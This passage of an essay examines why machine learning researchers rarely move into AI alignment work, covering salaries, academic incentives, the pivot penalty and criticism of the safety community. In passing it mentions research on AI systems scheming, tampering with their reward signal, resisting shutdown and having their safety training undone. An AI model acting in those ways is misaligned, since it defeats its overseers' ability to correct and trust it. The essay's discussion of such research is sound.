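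Junior academics, by contrast, can earn more by moving to government. A research associate who leaves the Turing Institute for the AI Security Institute gains at least £33,000 a year. Low government pay therefore can't explain why postdoctoral researchers don't join, though it may well stop people at OpenAI. It also doesn't affect a professor who changes topic and keeps the same job.

### The bidding of 2025

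The most famous pay offers of recent years went to very few people. In the summer of 2025, Meta began recruiting researchers from its competitors for a new superintelligence laboratory. The New York Times reported that one 24-year-old was offered about $250 million in cash and shares over four years. Meta hired roughly 50 people for the laboratory before it paused recruitment that August, and most probably received much less. Fifty people are about one in ten thousand of the 523,000 AI authors and inventors in Stanford HAI's figures.

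Offers like these can't directly explain why an ordinary researcher stays in mainstream machine learning, but they may still affect people who never receive one. If someone on a leading capabilities team thinks they have a 1 in 200 chance of a $50 million offer, the expected value is $250,000, nearly as much as the whole private cost in the examples of Nadia and Tomas. The few people who did receive offers may also matter disproportionately, if they are as much better than their colleagues as Meta evidently believed.

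### Safety and capabilities teams at the same company

A researcher who already works at a frontier company could avoid most of these losses by moving to its safety team, as long as the two teams pay the same. They appear to at OpenAI, where a misalignment research post and the RL and reasoning post both pay $295,000 to $445,000. *Researcher, Pretraining Safety*, from October 2025, has the same range as *Researcher, Synthetic RL*, a capabilities post, at $310,000 to $460,000. A post in agent safety and a research post on personal AI systems both pay $380,000 to $500,000. Some of the company's capabilities posts pay less than its alignment posts. *Researcher, Context*, on a team that trains agents, listed $250,000 to $380,000 in May 2026.

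Alignment and pretraining pay are less equal at Anthropic, and the gap has changed over time. A January 2026 copy of its advertisement for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* listed $315,000 to $340,000, while *Research Engineer, Pre-training* listed $340,000 to $425,000. The gap may have been partly an accident of timing, because Anthropic had offered pretraining engineers the same $315,000 to $340,000 in April 2025 and may have updated one advertisement before the other. By March 2026, it had raised the alignment range to $350,000–$500,000.

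It was still in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) on 30 June. By then, however, Anthropic's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, Pre-training* listed pay of up to $850,000, as did its *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, which is a safety post like the alignment job.

| Company and date | Safety team | Capabilities team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, around late 2025 | Pretraining safety: $310,000–$460,000 | Synthetic RL: $310,000–$460,000 |
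| OpenAI, 2026 | Misalignment research: $295,000–$445,000 | RL and reasoning: $295,000–$445,000 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Alignment: $295,000–$500,000 | RL and reasoning: $295,000–$445,000 |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Alignment Science: $315,000–$340,000 | Pretraining: $340,000–$425,000 |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Alignment Science: $350,000–$500,000 | Pretraining: $350,000–$850,000 |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Interpretability: $350,000–$850,000 | Pretraining: $350,000–$850,000 |

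Anthropic doesn't generally pay less for safety work, but a very senior pretraining researcher might lose up to $350,000 a year in salary by moving to Alignment Science. The loss could also be zero, because the higher maximum in the pretraining advertisement may only mean that it covers more senior levels, and people at the same level may earn the same on either team.

Equity is a bigger gap in the evidence. Neither company publishes how many shares it gives to each team, and two people with equal salaries could have very unequal incomes. But someone who transfers within a company would normally keep their unvested shares, which they would lose if they left.

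With that reservation, pay does little to explain why a capabilities researcher at OpenAI doesn't join its alignment team. If pay was all Tomas expected to lose by switching, he should accept a transfer at equal pay. If he still doesn't want to move, either he expected to lose something else or he values the switch less than he said.

OpenAI and Anthropic already offer safety work at the same salary as capabilities work, so transfers within these companies come close to an experiment that would separate the effect of researchers' beliefs from the effect of what they would personally lose by switching. Neither company publishes how many capabilities staff apply to transfer. The number who succeed would be less informative, because a team with ten vacancies can take only ten people however many apply.

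### What universities reward

A professor who turns a computer vision group into an alignment group keeps the same salary but may lose standing. A PhD student who hopes to become a professor may also lose standing by switching. Hiring and tenure committees look at citations and papers in prestigious venues, and a researcher who changes topic may have fewer of both for a few years.

A PhD student who talked to academics about AI safety found that they worried about being unable to publish or not being taken seriously by colleagues. They often cared most about finding a way to combine safety with an academic career. This is evidence of what academics feared in about 2022, not of how committees decided.

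*Reshaping the AI Industry*, an essay on how to draw researchers into safety, makes the stronger claim that a paper's success depends mainly on how much it improves capabilities. The essay offers no data for this, and the steep rise of safety papers in the conference count suggests that the claim is at least out of date. One of the three papers that won an outstanding paper award at ICLR 2025 was about how easily people can undo language models' safety training.

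The growth in accepted papers shows that a young researcher can now build an ordinary publication record in safety, which was barely possible in 2019. It doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers have become more favorable to safety papers. If authors submitted 400 safety papers in one year and 5,000 in a later one, and the conferences accepted 100 and then 1,000, the number of accepted papers would have grown tenfold while the acceptance rate fell from 25% to 20%. A fair test would compare the acceptance rates of safety papers and other papers of similar quality, but the count covers only accepted papers.

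That record is easier to build on topics with benchmarks, such as jailbreaks, than on vaguer ones, such as scheming. Academics who want tenure therefore have a reason to choose the safety topics that most resemble mainstream machine learning, which may partly explain why alignment research in the narrow sense accounts for a minority of the safety papers.

Seniority makes the problem worse, because the senior researchers who judge junior ones seem less sympathetic to alignment research. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that in the 2022 AI Impacts survey, researchers with five years' experience or less were more sympathetic to it than those with more. The PhD student likewise found postdoctoral researchers and professors the most dismissive, though he had spoken to only a handful of professors. He suspected this was partly because their status depended on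 their present field. In Gates's interviews, however, the researchers who accepted both risk arguments had a higher average h-index. Even if senior researchers are less sympathetic on average, there may be enough sympathetic ones to fill a hiring committee. Nobody seems to have studied how hiring committees treat safety candidates.

Safety employers judge candidates on different evidence. The AI Security Institute accepts blog posts alongside technical publications as evidence of good work, and METR uses take-home tests and an in-person work trial. Anthropic's Alignment Science team doesn't require any formal qualification. This makes it easier to enter safety work from outside academia, but harder to return to academia afterwards. The PhD student found that academics tended to ignore blog posts but take papers seriously, even those that hadn't been peer reviewed. Someone who spends three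 years at a nonprofit writing influential blog posts could be a strong candidate for every safety organisation but a weak one for a professorship. A cautious postdoctoral researcher may reasonably see this as a drawback even if the nonprofit pays twice as much.

### Computing power and unreleased models

Researchers also want to work where they can run the experiments that colleagues will talk about. In 2026 those experiments often require access to the newest models, which most academics can use only after release and whose internals they can't examine.

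The AI Security Institute advertises "pre-release access to multiple frontier models and ample compute". It can also compare the written reasoning of models from several companies, which they normally keep secret from one another. For someone interested in how models reason, this is better access than any single company could offer. By August 2026, METR had begun placing its own researchers inside frontier companies to investigate incidents and test how well the companies monitor their AI agents, according to METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*.

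These arrangements are good evidence that safety work has gained standing, because companies don't open unreleased models to people they don't take seriously. But the arrangements help only the few hundred people at such organisations. A professor who takes up alignment gets no new access, and has to work with open models or whatever the companies choose to share. This matters less for some topics, as the experiments of Chen and colleagues on small open models showed, but it is an obstacle for anyone who wants to study the most capable systems.

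Inside a company, researchers' access to computing power depends on how managers divide it. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new alignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get enough for its research. His case is now more than two years old, and neither OpenAI nor its competitors publish how much their safety teams receive. A capabilities researcher considering a transfer might still remember it, because the new job could offer the same salary but less computing power.

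### Prestige inside companies

Equal salaries are a sign of alignment researchers' professional standing. A company that saw alignment as public relations would have little reason to pay its alignment researchers up to $500,000, or to give an interpretability researcher the same salary range as someone who trains its main model. When Anthropic raised the top of its pretraining range in 2026, it also raised the top of its interpretability range, from the $560,000 listed in January to $850,000.

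Prestige also comes from the product, which gives capabilities teams an advantage that pay can't remove. OpenAI introduces its RL and reasoning team as the people behind o1 and o3, two of its best-known models. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling* describes training the company's main models as work that "directly shapes the company's future". An alignment researcher's greatest success may be preventing a disaster, which is hard to demonstrate to an employer. Job advertisements are written to flatter the reader, so they are weak evidence of how colleagues regard each other, but capabilities teams do have more visible achievements to take credit for.

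The gap in pay and standing may be narrowing. Anthropic's alignment researchers now assess new models before release, which connects their work to launches that everyone in the company cares about. Government pay has moved much less. According to IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, the top salary at the AI Security Institute was £145,000 in both 2025 and 2026, because the institute raised the base salary by £2,755 and cut the allowance by the same amount. METR's range rose by about 80% over roughly the same period, so researchers choosing between the two now have a much stronger financial reason to choose METR.

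### How often researchers name money or status

Few researchers say that pay keeps them out of alignment research, and Gates's interviewees did not give it as one of their main reasons for refusing. In early 2021, the organisation AI Safety Support asked people interested in safety what was holding them back and what would help. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that academics were less concerned about funding than industry professionals were, which its author found surprising.

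This finding is based on few responses. The analysis gives the number of respondents for only two questions. For one, 89 people from industry and 31 from academia answered, and for the other, 38 and 27 did. With 31 respondents, the margin of error on a percentage can be up to 18 points either way. The respondents also weren't a sample of machine learning researchers. One of the organisers estimated that half came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, so they already cared about the subject.

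If the difference is real, it isn't very surprising. An academic who changes topic keeps their salary, whereas an engineer who leaves a company to study alignment needs someone else to pay them. Academics have also turned down industry pay, and those who care most about money have tended to leave academia. A person can also worry a great deal about publication without being concerned about funding.

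The same analysis found that industry professionals were much more interested than academics in jobs, internships, fellowships and the value of a credential, while academics wanted reading lists and project ideas. It also covers 61 people who took an introductory course on AI safety. Only two of them planned to seek funding next, but the vast majority planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship, all of which usually pay, so money may still have mattered to them.

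Interviews probably understate how much pay and status matter. Someone who has just agreed that AI might kill everyone will find it hard to admit that they would rather keep their shares. "It isn't really my area" is much more comfortable to say, and it may also be true. Status is even harder to report, because people often mistake its appeal for interest in the topic. A topic that everyone at a conference is discussing feels exciting, and a researcher who chooses it may sincerely believe that prestige played no part.

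People in the safety community may also make the opposite error and overrate money as an explanation, because it lets them avoid the thought that a well-informed colleague looked at their research and found it unconvincing.

Survey researchers have a method for asking about motives that people don't like to admit. They give half the respondents a list of four harmless reasons for not switching, and the other half the same list with "I would earn less" added. Each person reports only how many reasons apply to them, not which. If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.2, about 40% of the second group must have counted the loss of pay, though the survey doesn't reveal which people did. A second version could add "my colleagues would respect me less" instead. Nobody appears to have tried this with machine learning researchers, and it would be easy to include in the next large survey.

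## Expertise that does not transfer

Researchers who say alignment isn't their area may well be right. Someone who has spent ten years on medical imaging is probably very good at it, and may not be nearly as good at alignment. How much this should count against switching depends on whether the researcher is thinking about the years already spent or the work still to come.

### Sunk costs and switching costs

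Suppose a researcher says, "I've put ten years into medical imaging, so I can't start on alignment now." She may mean that leaving would waste those ten years. This is the sunk-cost fallacy, since the years are gone whether she stays or leaves. But she may instead mean that those years made her one of the best people in her subfield, and that she would be a beginner in alignment. This is a real disadvantage of switching, because it affects what she can achieve from now on.

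A machine learning researcher may stay in her field because of what she can do with her skills, reputation and contacts, or because of the years she spent acquiring them. If she would still stay had she acquired them all in a single week, the first reason explains her choice, and if she would then be happy to leave, the second does.

The question is an imperfect test because she may expect to feel miserable about abandoning ten years of work, and that misery is a future harm even though its cause is in the past. Unlike lost skill, it may go away if she stops thinking of those years as wasted.

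In the decision model, the ten years themselves belong in neither *s* nor *C*. Being a beginner can affect both, because it can lower her results and slow her career. She has to keep these two effects separate, or she will count the same loss twice.

A long investment can also distort a researcher's judgement of the work itself. David Duvenaud, the Toronto professor who had spent hundreds of hours on safety research, told Gates that many academics have "pretty flimsy stories or reasons" for working in their niche. A book had once drawn him to Bayesian statistics by presenting it as a single, simple way to handle all uncertainty. He later took up deep learning reluctantly because it clearly worked, although he found it intellectually unsatisfying. He concluded that having a principled reason to use a method makes it very easy to fool yourself. A researcher in this position would sincerely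 say that her method will win in the long run, without mentioning the ten years she had spent on it.

### The pivot penalty

*The pivot penalty in research* (Hill et al., 2025) measured how often scientists' papers become highly cited when they move away from their earlier work. It compared the journals cited by each of millions of papers with the journals its authors had cited in their recent work. The size of the pivot runs from 0, when a new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, to 1, when it cites none of them. About 7.4% of the papers with the smallest pivots were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest.

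Hill and colleagues found the penalty in nearly every field and at every career stage, as well as in patents, and it has grown over the past five decades. People may change topic because their old work was going badly, which could explain the penalty without the move itself being to blame. They therefore also looked at outside shocks such as the COVID-19 pandemic, which drew many scientists into new topics whatever the state of their careers, and found the penalty there too.

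The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a public review of an earlier version, praises the data but raises other possible explanations for the penalty, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. It also suggests that the research does not explore the benefits of pivoting enough. The study measures pivoting by comparing each paper with the scientist's own recent work, so someone who changed topic five years ago and stayed there no longer counts as pivoting. The penalty therefore applies to people entering a new field and may be much smaller once they have settled in, which matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to switch.

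How long the pivot penalty lasts can decide whether Nadia, the invented researcher in video compression, should move to safety work. She expected to achieve 5 units there, worth $500,000 to her, at a private cost of $300,000. Suppose that estimate assumed she would be as good at safety work as at compression, but the penalty cuts her results by the same proportion as the drop from 7.4% to 2.2%. If the penalty lasted for her whole career, she would achieve about 1.5 units, worth $150,000, and should stay in compression. If it lasted for only the first three years out of 20, she would achieve about 4.5 units, worth nearly $450,000, and should still move.

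### The price of a new topic

In *The Elasticity of Science*, the economist Myers (2020) estimated how much funding it takes to get biomedical scientists to change direction. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes sets aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for proposals on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers collected data on who applied and compared the aims of each call for proposals with the applicants' earlier publications.

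A scientist who ignores a generous funding call and applies to a smaller one closer to her own work is in effect turning down money to avoid changing topic. Myers used many such choices to work out how scientists weigh funding against staying on topic. In his summary, *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), he estimated that it would take about $4 million in expected funding to get a scientist to change her work by 30%, which is more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants. The abstract of an earlier draft, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the amount needed for a "qualitatively small" change at an extra $1 million a year.

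How closely a funding call matched a scientist's earlier work affected whether they applied far more than the amount of money on offer did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Scientists seem to apply mainly when a call almost exactly matches their existing work.

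Winning a grant changed what scientists worked on. Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic of the funding call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

The $4 million can't be compared directly with Nadia's private cost of $300,000, because it is research funding, much of which pays for staff and equipment. It also measures how reluctant scientists are to switch, but not why. A scientist might ignore a funding call because she commits the sunk-cost fallacy, because she loves her topic or because she would be hopeless at anything else. The pivot penalty is better evidence that scientists really lose something by switching, because it measures how the new work turned out.

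### What carries over to alignment research

Neither study concerns a young field like alignment, where newcomers may face a smaller penalty. Much of the difficulty of entering an established field comes from the people already in it. A physicist who takes up virology has to compete with people who have studied viruses for twenty years. But the 28 safety researchers whom Chen and colleagues compared with AI agents had spent an average of 2.5 years in the field.

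A machine learning researcher who moves to alignment also keeps more of their tools than a biologist who moves to a new disease. The biologist may need different equipment, different animals and staff with different training. The machine learning researcher will still train neural networks, run them on the same kind of hardware and measure what they do.

Alignment has few experienced researchers to learn from, and they disagree about what counts as progress. A newcomer to machine translation can ask dozens of colleagues which ideas have already failed, but a newcomer to alignment may spend a year on an idea that somebody tried and never published. Beginners depend more on advice when the question is vague, so the shortage of experienced colleagues is probably a bigger problem for work on scheming than for work on jailbreaks.

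Citations are also a poor measure of how much a paper reduces AI risk, which is what matters to someone who switches because of that risk. A rarely cited paper on a neglected problem may reduce it more than a highly cited one on a problem many people already work on. The pivot penalty is therefore better evidence about *C*, the loss to the researcher's career, than about *s*. The calculation for Nadia treated the penalty as a fall in *s*, which is probably too pessimistic.

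Nobody seems to have measured the penalty for moving into alignment, though a first attempt would be fairly easy using safety papers from the main machine learning conferences. For authors who previously worked in other areas, one could compare citations to their first safety paper with citations to their other papers from the same year, then check whether the gap shrinks by their third or fourth safety paper.

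### Distance between subfields

Much current alignment work studies language models and the agents built from them, so researchers who already train or test such models have the least to learn. Natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, is therefore now very close to alignment. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by pursuing a reward, is also close because badly designed rewards are a central alignment problem. Security researchers know how to reason about an opponent looking for ways around the rules, which helps with both jailbreaks and models that hide what they are doing. Statisticians can help estimate how often rare failures occur.

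Research on proofs of faster convergence, robot hardware or medical scans is further from alignment research. But a researcher's experience with alignment methods is a better guide to how much they would have to learn than their subfield or the kind of data they work with. For example, a computer vision researcher who studies what individual parts of an image classifier respond to is already doing interpretability, and may have less to learn than an NLP researcher who compiles dictionaries for rare languages.

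Gates's interviews are the main evidence on whether researchers in nearby subfields are also more receptive. The table shows the share of each group who never called an argument valid, and Gates's plans for outreach to them.

| Subfield | Never accepted the alignment-problem argument | Never accepted the instrumental-incentives argument | Gates's plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inference | 12% | 22% (of 9 people) | Reach out more |
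| Reinforcement learning | 30% | 42% (of 19) | Reach out more |
| Near-term safety and related | 18% | 29% (of 17) | Interesting to reach out to |
| Mathematics and theory | 56% | 44% (of 16) | Interesting to reach out to |
| NLP | 58% | 45% (of 11) | Interesting to reach out to |
| Optimization | 38% | 46% (of 13) | Less of a priority |
| Computer vision | 57% | 47% (of 19) | Less of a priority |

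Gates warned that these analyses "were chaotic and should not be trusted". In the smallest group, one person changing their mind would move the result by more than ten percentage points. The results also depend on how Gates and her co-analyst sorted people into subfields. The share of those in deep learning who had never accepted the alignment-problem argument was 55% when they sorted by what people said in the interview, but 35% when they sorted by people's websites and Google Scholar profiles.

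Gates planned to approach NLP researchers but not computer vision researchers, even though the two groups gave almost identical answers about both arguments. This was partly because she was looking for subfields whose skills overlap with existing alignment research, not just for sympathetic people. The NLP researchers also showed the most interest in working on alignment, but only six of them gave a usable answer to that question.

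Switching to alignment from almost any other subfield of machine learning should also have become easier since 2022. Language models were then one topic among many, but researchers in vision, robotics and other subfields now often use the same kinds of model. A researcher who last looked at alignment in 2022 may therefore be overestimating how much they would have to learn.

### Career stage

Doctoral students usually have the least expertise to lose. The best evidence on people at this stage comes from PhD admissions. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that applicants are less likely to be admitted the further they move from their previous field, but the effect is small. An average pivot lowers the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 15%. This reduction appeared to be about 74% smaller for applicants with a recommender in the new field,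 though the difference was statistically significant on only two of the three measures of pivoting.

These figures describe admissions decisions, not the quality of the students' later research. They also apply before the degree begins. A student in the third year of a PhD may need an extra year to finish on a new topic, and may have a supervisor who can't judge the work or whose grant pays for something else. Losing the supervisor's help often matters more to that student than losing three years of expertise.

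An assistant professor risks more from a temporary fall in output, because the university will decide within a few years whether to keep them. Suppose a professor publishes 2.5 good papers a year, which would make 15 after six years. If changing topic cuts this to one a year for two years, the total falls to 12. If the department expects 14, the professor loses the job for want of those three papers. After tenure, the same shortfall would mean losing some prestige and perhaps a grant. The same pivot penalty can therefore justify staying in a field before tenure and be almost irrelevant a few years later. Waiting for tenure is a reasonable plan for someone who expects the risk to be decades away, but a poor one if they expect advanced AI in five years.

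A full professor with a research group has a secure job but has invested a great deal of expertise in other people. Five students may be halfway through theses on the old topic, and the grants that pay them may require results on it. The professor also loses standing as a reviewer and adviser in the old subfield. Most of these problems are smaller if the change is gradual, with new students starting on alignment while the others finish, but this may take four or five years. Grants rarely pay for the transition itself. In 2019, Myers knew of none meant simply to let scientists change their laboratory's focus.

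An industry engineer who moves to safety work may lose very little usable skill. The ability to run large training jobs and to build and debug data pipelines is as useful to a safety team as to any other. Knowledge of one company's systems loses its value after any change of employer, but a transfer within the company avoids most of that loss. Moving from engineering to research may be harder, because there is no specification to work from and most ideas fail. Someone who wants to avoid this can look for an engineering post on a safety team.

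In the interviews, Gates found no difference in h-index between people who were willing to work on alignment and people who weren't, and age also made little difference. If lost expertise were the main obstacle, established researchers should be less willing to switch than beginners. However, the groups were small, so Gates could easily have missed a moderate effect of seniority.

### Partial switches

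Adding one alignment project to an existing programme avoids most of these losses. The assistant professor still publishes enough for tenure, the full professor's students finish their theses, and everyone can return to their previous work if the project fails. The researcher also learns something about their own *s*, which they could otherwise only guess. The pivot penalty grows with distance from a researcher's existing work, so a closely related project should suffer less from it.

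Many of the people Gates interviewed seem to have had this in mind when asked about alignment. Some took "alignment" to mean ethics, though, so they may have been turning down ethics work rather than alignment research.

A partial switch can be slow because learning a field takes about the same number of hours however the researcher spreads them out. If a topic requires three months of full-time study before someone can contribute, a person who spends a tenth of their time on it will need two and a half years, and by then the field will have moved on. If it requires two weeks, they will be ready in about five months. A partial switch therefore suits researchers whose work is already close to alignment. Those further away may do better with an uninterrupted period, such as a sabbatical, or with a collaborator who already knows the field.

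Researchers who choose the nearest project also tend to end up on benchmarked topics that are already crowded. If a hundred researchers partially switched this way, they could write a hundred papers on jailbreaks and none on how to tell whether a model is scheming. Some problems probably need someone to think about them every day for years.

Part-time projects are also the first thing people drop when they get busy or discouraged. Duvenaud kept his own research programme but abandoned his safety projects halfway, and he told Gates that he couldn't point to any concrete contribution.

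He doesn't seem to have stayed in his area mainly to avoid losing his expertise. His research was meant to improve large-scale simulations, such as weather models, and he called his choice of it "almost a lifestyle issue". He liked working out an idea with a few people, getting a proof of concept to work and letting others build on it. He also thought status was probably his strongest motive, though he found it hard to think clearly about that. He enjoyed being asked for his opinion and not having a large, explicit hierarchy above him. He could lose these things by moving to a big research team even if he had the skills for the work.

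He evidently had some of them, since he later co-authored *Sycophancy to subterfuge*, which has little to do with weather. But he wasn't a complete newcomer, so his example is weak evidence of how one would fare.

His unfinished papers suggest that the last part of a partial switch can be worth more than the first. If a half-finished paper needs another 50 hours and would be worth 100 hours to the field, its author should finish it, even if the first 400 hours were a mistake. Continuing only because of the hours already spent would be the sunk-cost fallacy.

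## Dislike of the safety community's culture

A researcher who thinks alignment research is worthwhile, and has the skills for it, may still not want to spend a career among the people who do it. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in *Publish or perish* (2023) that there are roughly three AI safety communities: people in universities, people at the companies building large models, and the rest, many of whom belong to effective altruism or write on the web forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Most complaints about "the safety community" are about this last group. It grew out of the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about 25 years ago. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that many prominent researchers say his writings on existential risk and his Harry Potter fan fiction drew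 them into the field. LessWrong became the main forum of the "rationalists", who discuss how to reason well and often share his concerns. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their donations and careers, began with causes such as malaria nets but took up AI risk early. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how forums, careers advice, forecasting and prize competitions connected these overlapping groups, and how money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried expanded them in 2022, shortly before his exchange went bankrupt.

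People complain about the quality of the safety community's work, its members' manners and their politics, but only complaints about quality affect whether the work is worth doing. Nadia, the invented video compression researcher, valued her contribution to safety at $500,000 and her private cost at $300,000. If she decided the field's methods were half as good as she had assumed, her contribution would be worth $250,000 and she would stay where she is. If she instead respected the work but would give up $250,000 over her career to avoid the people, her private cost would rise to $550,000 and she would still stay, but she could change her mind if she found a safety job where she rarely met them.

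### Alarm presented as certainty

*On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Yudkowsky made a dramatic, seemingly overconfident prediction about technology at each stage of his career and hasn't obviously learned from the apparent mistakes. It concludes that his estimates of AI risk deserve no more weight than those of other established alignment researchers, though its author later conceded that the post didn't support this conclusion well enough.

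Some safety researchers agree that the tone is a problem. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 safety experts what mistakes their movement had made, and four said that some of its voices push views that are too extreme or weird. Krueger leaned toward the opposite view, that people were too scared to say that AI might take over. The experts chose which topics to raise, so more than four may think some voices are too extreme or weird. Nobody from MIRI took part, although many of the 17 criticised it.

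This complaint is mostly about manners. Yudkowsky's record of overconfident predictions is a good reason to distrust his next one, but it doesn't affect whether a method for catching deceptive models works. Researchers also don't need to share his certainty of doom to have a reason to switch. The survey medians are only 5% and 10%, but many people would consider that high enough if they thought they could help reduce the risk.

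### Philosophy in place of experiments

Nine of the 17 experts thought the case for AI risk relied too heavily on theoretical arguments, especially those of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One of them, Alex Turner, objected to long chains of abstract reasoning and loose analogies that nobody tries to test. His example was Bostrom's warning that reinforcement learning trains an AI system to maximize reward, so it will tamper with its own reward signal. Turner said this may be true of some systems but isn't an inherent property of reinforcement learning.

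Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who are outside the field, go further in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They complain that the safety community has no standard argument to answer and no single text that unites it. They founded Mechanize, a company that critics accuse of helping to destroy the world, so they have a stake in whether people accept the arguments for AI risk. One commenter objected to their insistence that only empirical evidence should count. The objection is fair because nobody can observe an AI takeover in advance, but advocates should still test the parts of their argument that they can.

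This complaint is about quality, and a researcher who agrees with it has reason to expect less from the field. But it applies much better to older work. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's early theory by saying that there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on at the time, and said the best work is now all empirical. Even the experts who criticised the field's research were typically happier with its recent output.

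Experiments haven't ended the doubts about quality, however. Transformer describes a 2025 paper that compares studies of scheming to ape-language research from fifty years ago, when hopeful scientists read too much into what the animals did. According to the paper, most studies that report "rogue" behaviour come from a small, tight-knit group who already expect very capable AI soon. If so, the average study is less trustworthy, and a sceptical experimenter who joined the field might achieve more than another believer.

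### Forums instead of conferences

In his post, Krueger recounts urging safety researchers outside universities to publish at machine learning conferences. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy to learn. He noticed that staying out of conferences also protects them from competition, because a more skilled researcher is less likely to show that they are wrong, though he wasn't accusing them of bad motives.

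One commenter, who had worked on alignment full-time for two years without publishing a peer-reviewed paper on it, replied that for some projects writing a conference paper would cut the useful work done by half or more. The usual reason given for skipping peer review is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Another commenter answered that people can easily believe they are making progress on work that reviewers would quickly dismiss as duplicate or half-finished.

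Posting research on a forum is a matter of etiquette, and machine learning researchers now often see important papers on social media before they appear at a conference. Forum posts raise a concern about quality when nobody outside the author's circle has checked the result. The Alignment Forum makes outside criticism harder by requiring new members to earn the trust of existing ones, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough to qualify for membership.

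Newcomers no longer have to publish this way. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) noted that AI safety had no conference of its own, only workshops and panels at the large AI conferences. Those conferences have since accepted many safety papers.

### Little credit for outside researchers

The most detailed version of this complaint comes from interpretability. Safety researchers built a community around mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a neural network, but specialists in natural language processing were already studying the insides of language models. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that many of these specialists accused the newcomers of "rediscovering" existing methods, and that the newcomers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight. For example, people now often classify probing as a mechanistic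 method, though it existed long before mechanistic interpretability. Probing means training a simple classifier on a network's internal activity to find out what information it contains.

*Mechanistic?* (2024), by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, points out that in one common usage "mechanistic" describes who wrote a paper, not its methods or aims. Stephen Casper, an MIT PhD student (Filan, 2023), criticised the isolation of safety-motivated interpretability in a series of posts that includes *EIS V*. One reader agreed and suggested that a technique called causal scrubbing might duplicate earlier research by Geiger, Icard and Potts.

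Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the academic safety researcher who worked with Casper, criticised LessWrong on Twitter for five days in a row. *Arguing about LessWrong's engagement with external academic* reproduces the heated exchange that followed, mainly with the site's administrator, Oliver Habryka. They argued about how welcoming the forum is to outside researchers and how it had treated Hadfield-Menell's work.

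The safety community can also take disagreement less seriously than it should. A reader of the pilot study on introductory texts objected that it seemed to be based on the assumption that the risk arguments were right and only needed better framing. The reader wanted effective altruists to find out why knowledgeable machine learning researchers had different priorities.

The complaint that safety researchers repeat earlier work without citing it is partly about manners and partly about quality, since the repetition wastes time that the field could have spent on something new. It is an odd reason for an NLP researcher to stay away, though, because someone who knows which methods have already failed could save a safety team months. If the team listens, that researcher may reduce AI risk by more than most people would.

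### A few funders with a shared outlook

Kyunghyun Cho, a New York University professor known for his work on machine translation, told VentureBeat in 2023 that he was no fan of effective altruism, which he said was driving the whole discussion of existential risk (*Top AI researcher dismisses AI extinction fears, challenges ‘hero scientist’ narrative*). He thought too many people in Silicon Valley had a "savior complex". VentureBeat added that the Center for AI Safety, which had just released a widely signed statement on extinction risk, received over 90% of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism.

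Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI, according to Transformer, which it also funds. Donors linked to effective altruism also pay for much of the training of new alignment researchers.

Some objections to the donors' philosophy are political, but a more serious worry is that the donors' shared opinions decide which ideas anyone tests. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns of a "monoculture" in a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation, and four of the 17 experts said that too many people in the movement don't think for themselves. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.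 His organisation had depended on Open Philanthropy for most of its money, so a grant evidently doesn't always stop its recipient from criticising what other grantmakers like.

### Neglect of present harms

Cho also said that talk of extinction was "sucking the air out of the room". He had read the transcript of a US Senate hearing on AI and was disappointed to find no proposals for dealing with existing harms or increasing the benefits, for instance in healthcare.

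*Whose Safety?* (2026) makes a harsher political complaint, accusing the safety community of having deep ties to eugenics. It cites Gebru and Torres, who argue that a group of ideologies including transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism descends from eugenics. It also objects that AI companies write their own frameworks for catastrophic risk without consulting the public, and that these frameworks omit harms to Black people from the conditions that should make a company act.

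People can't determine whether an AI system will resist shutdown by tracing where an idea came from. The objection to the frameworks doesn't depend on the origins of ideas, and anyone can check it by reading the frameworks. But it concerns which harms companies should prioritize, so someone can agree with it entirely and still think alignment research would work.

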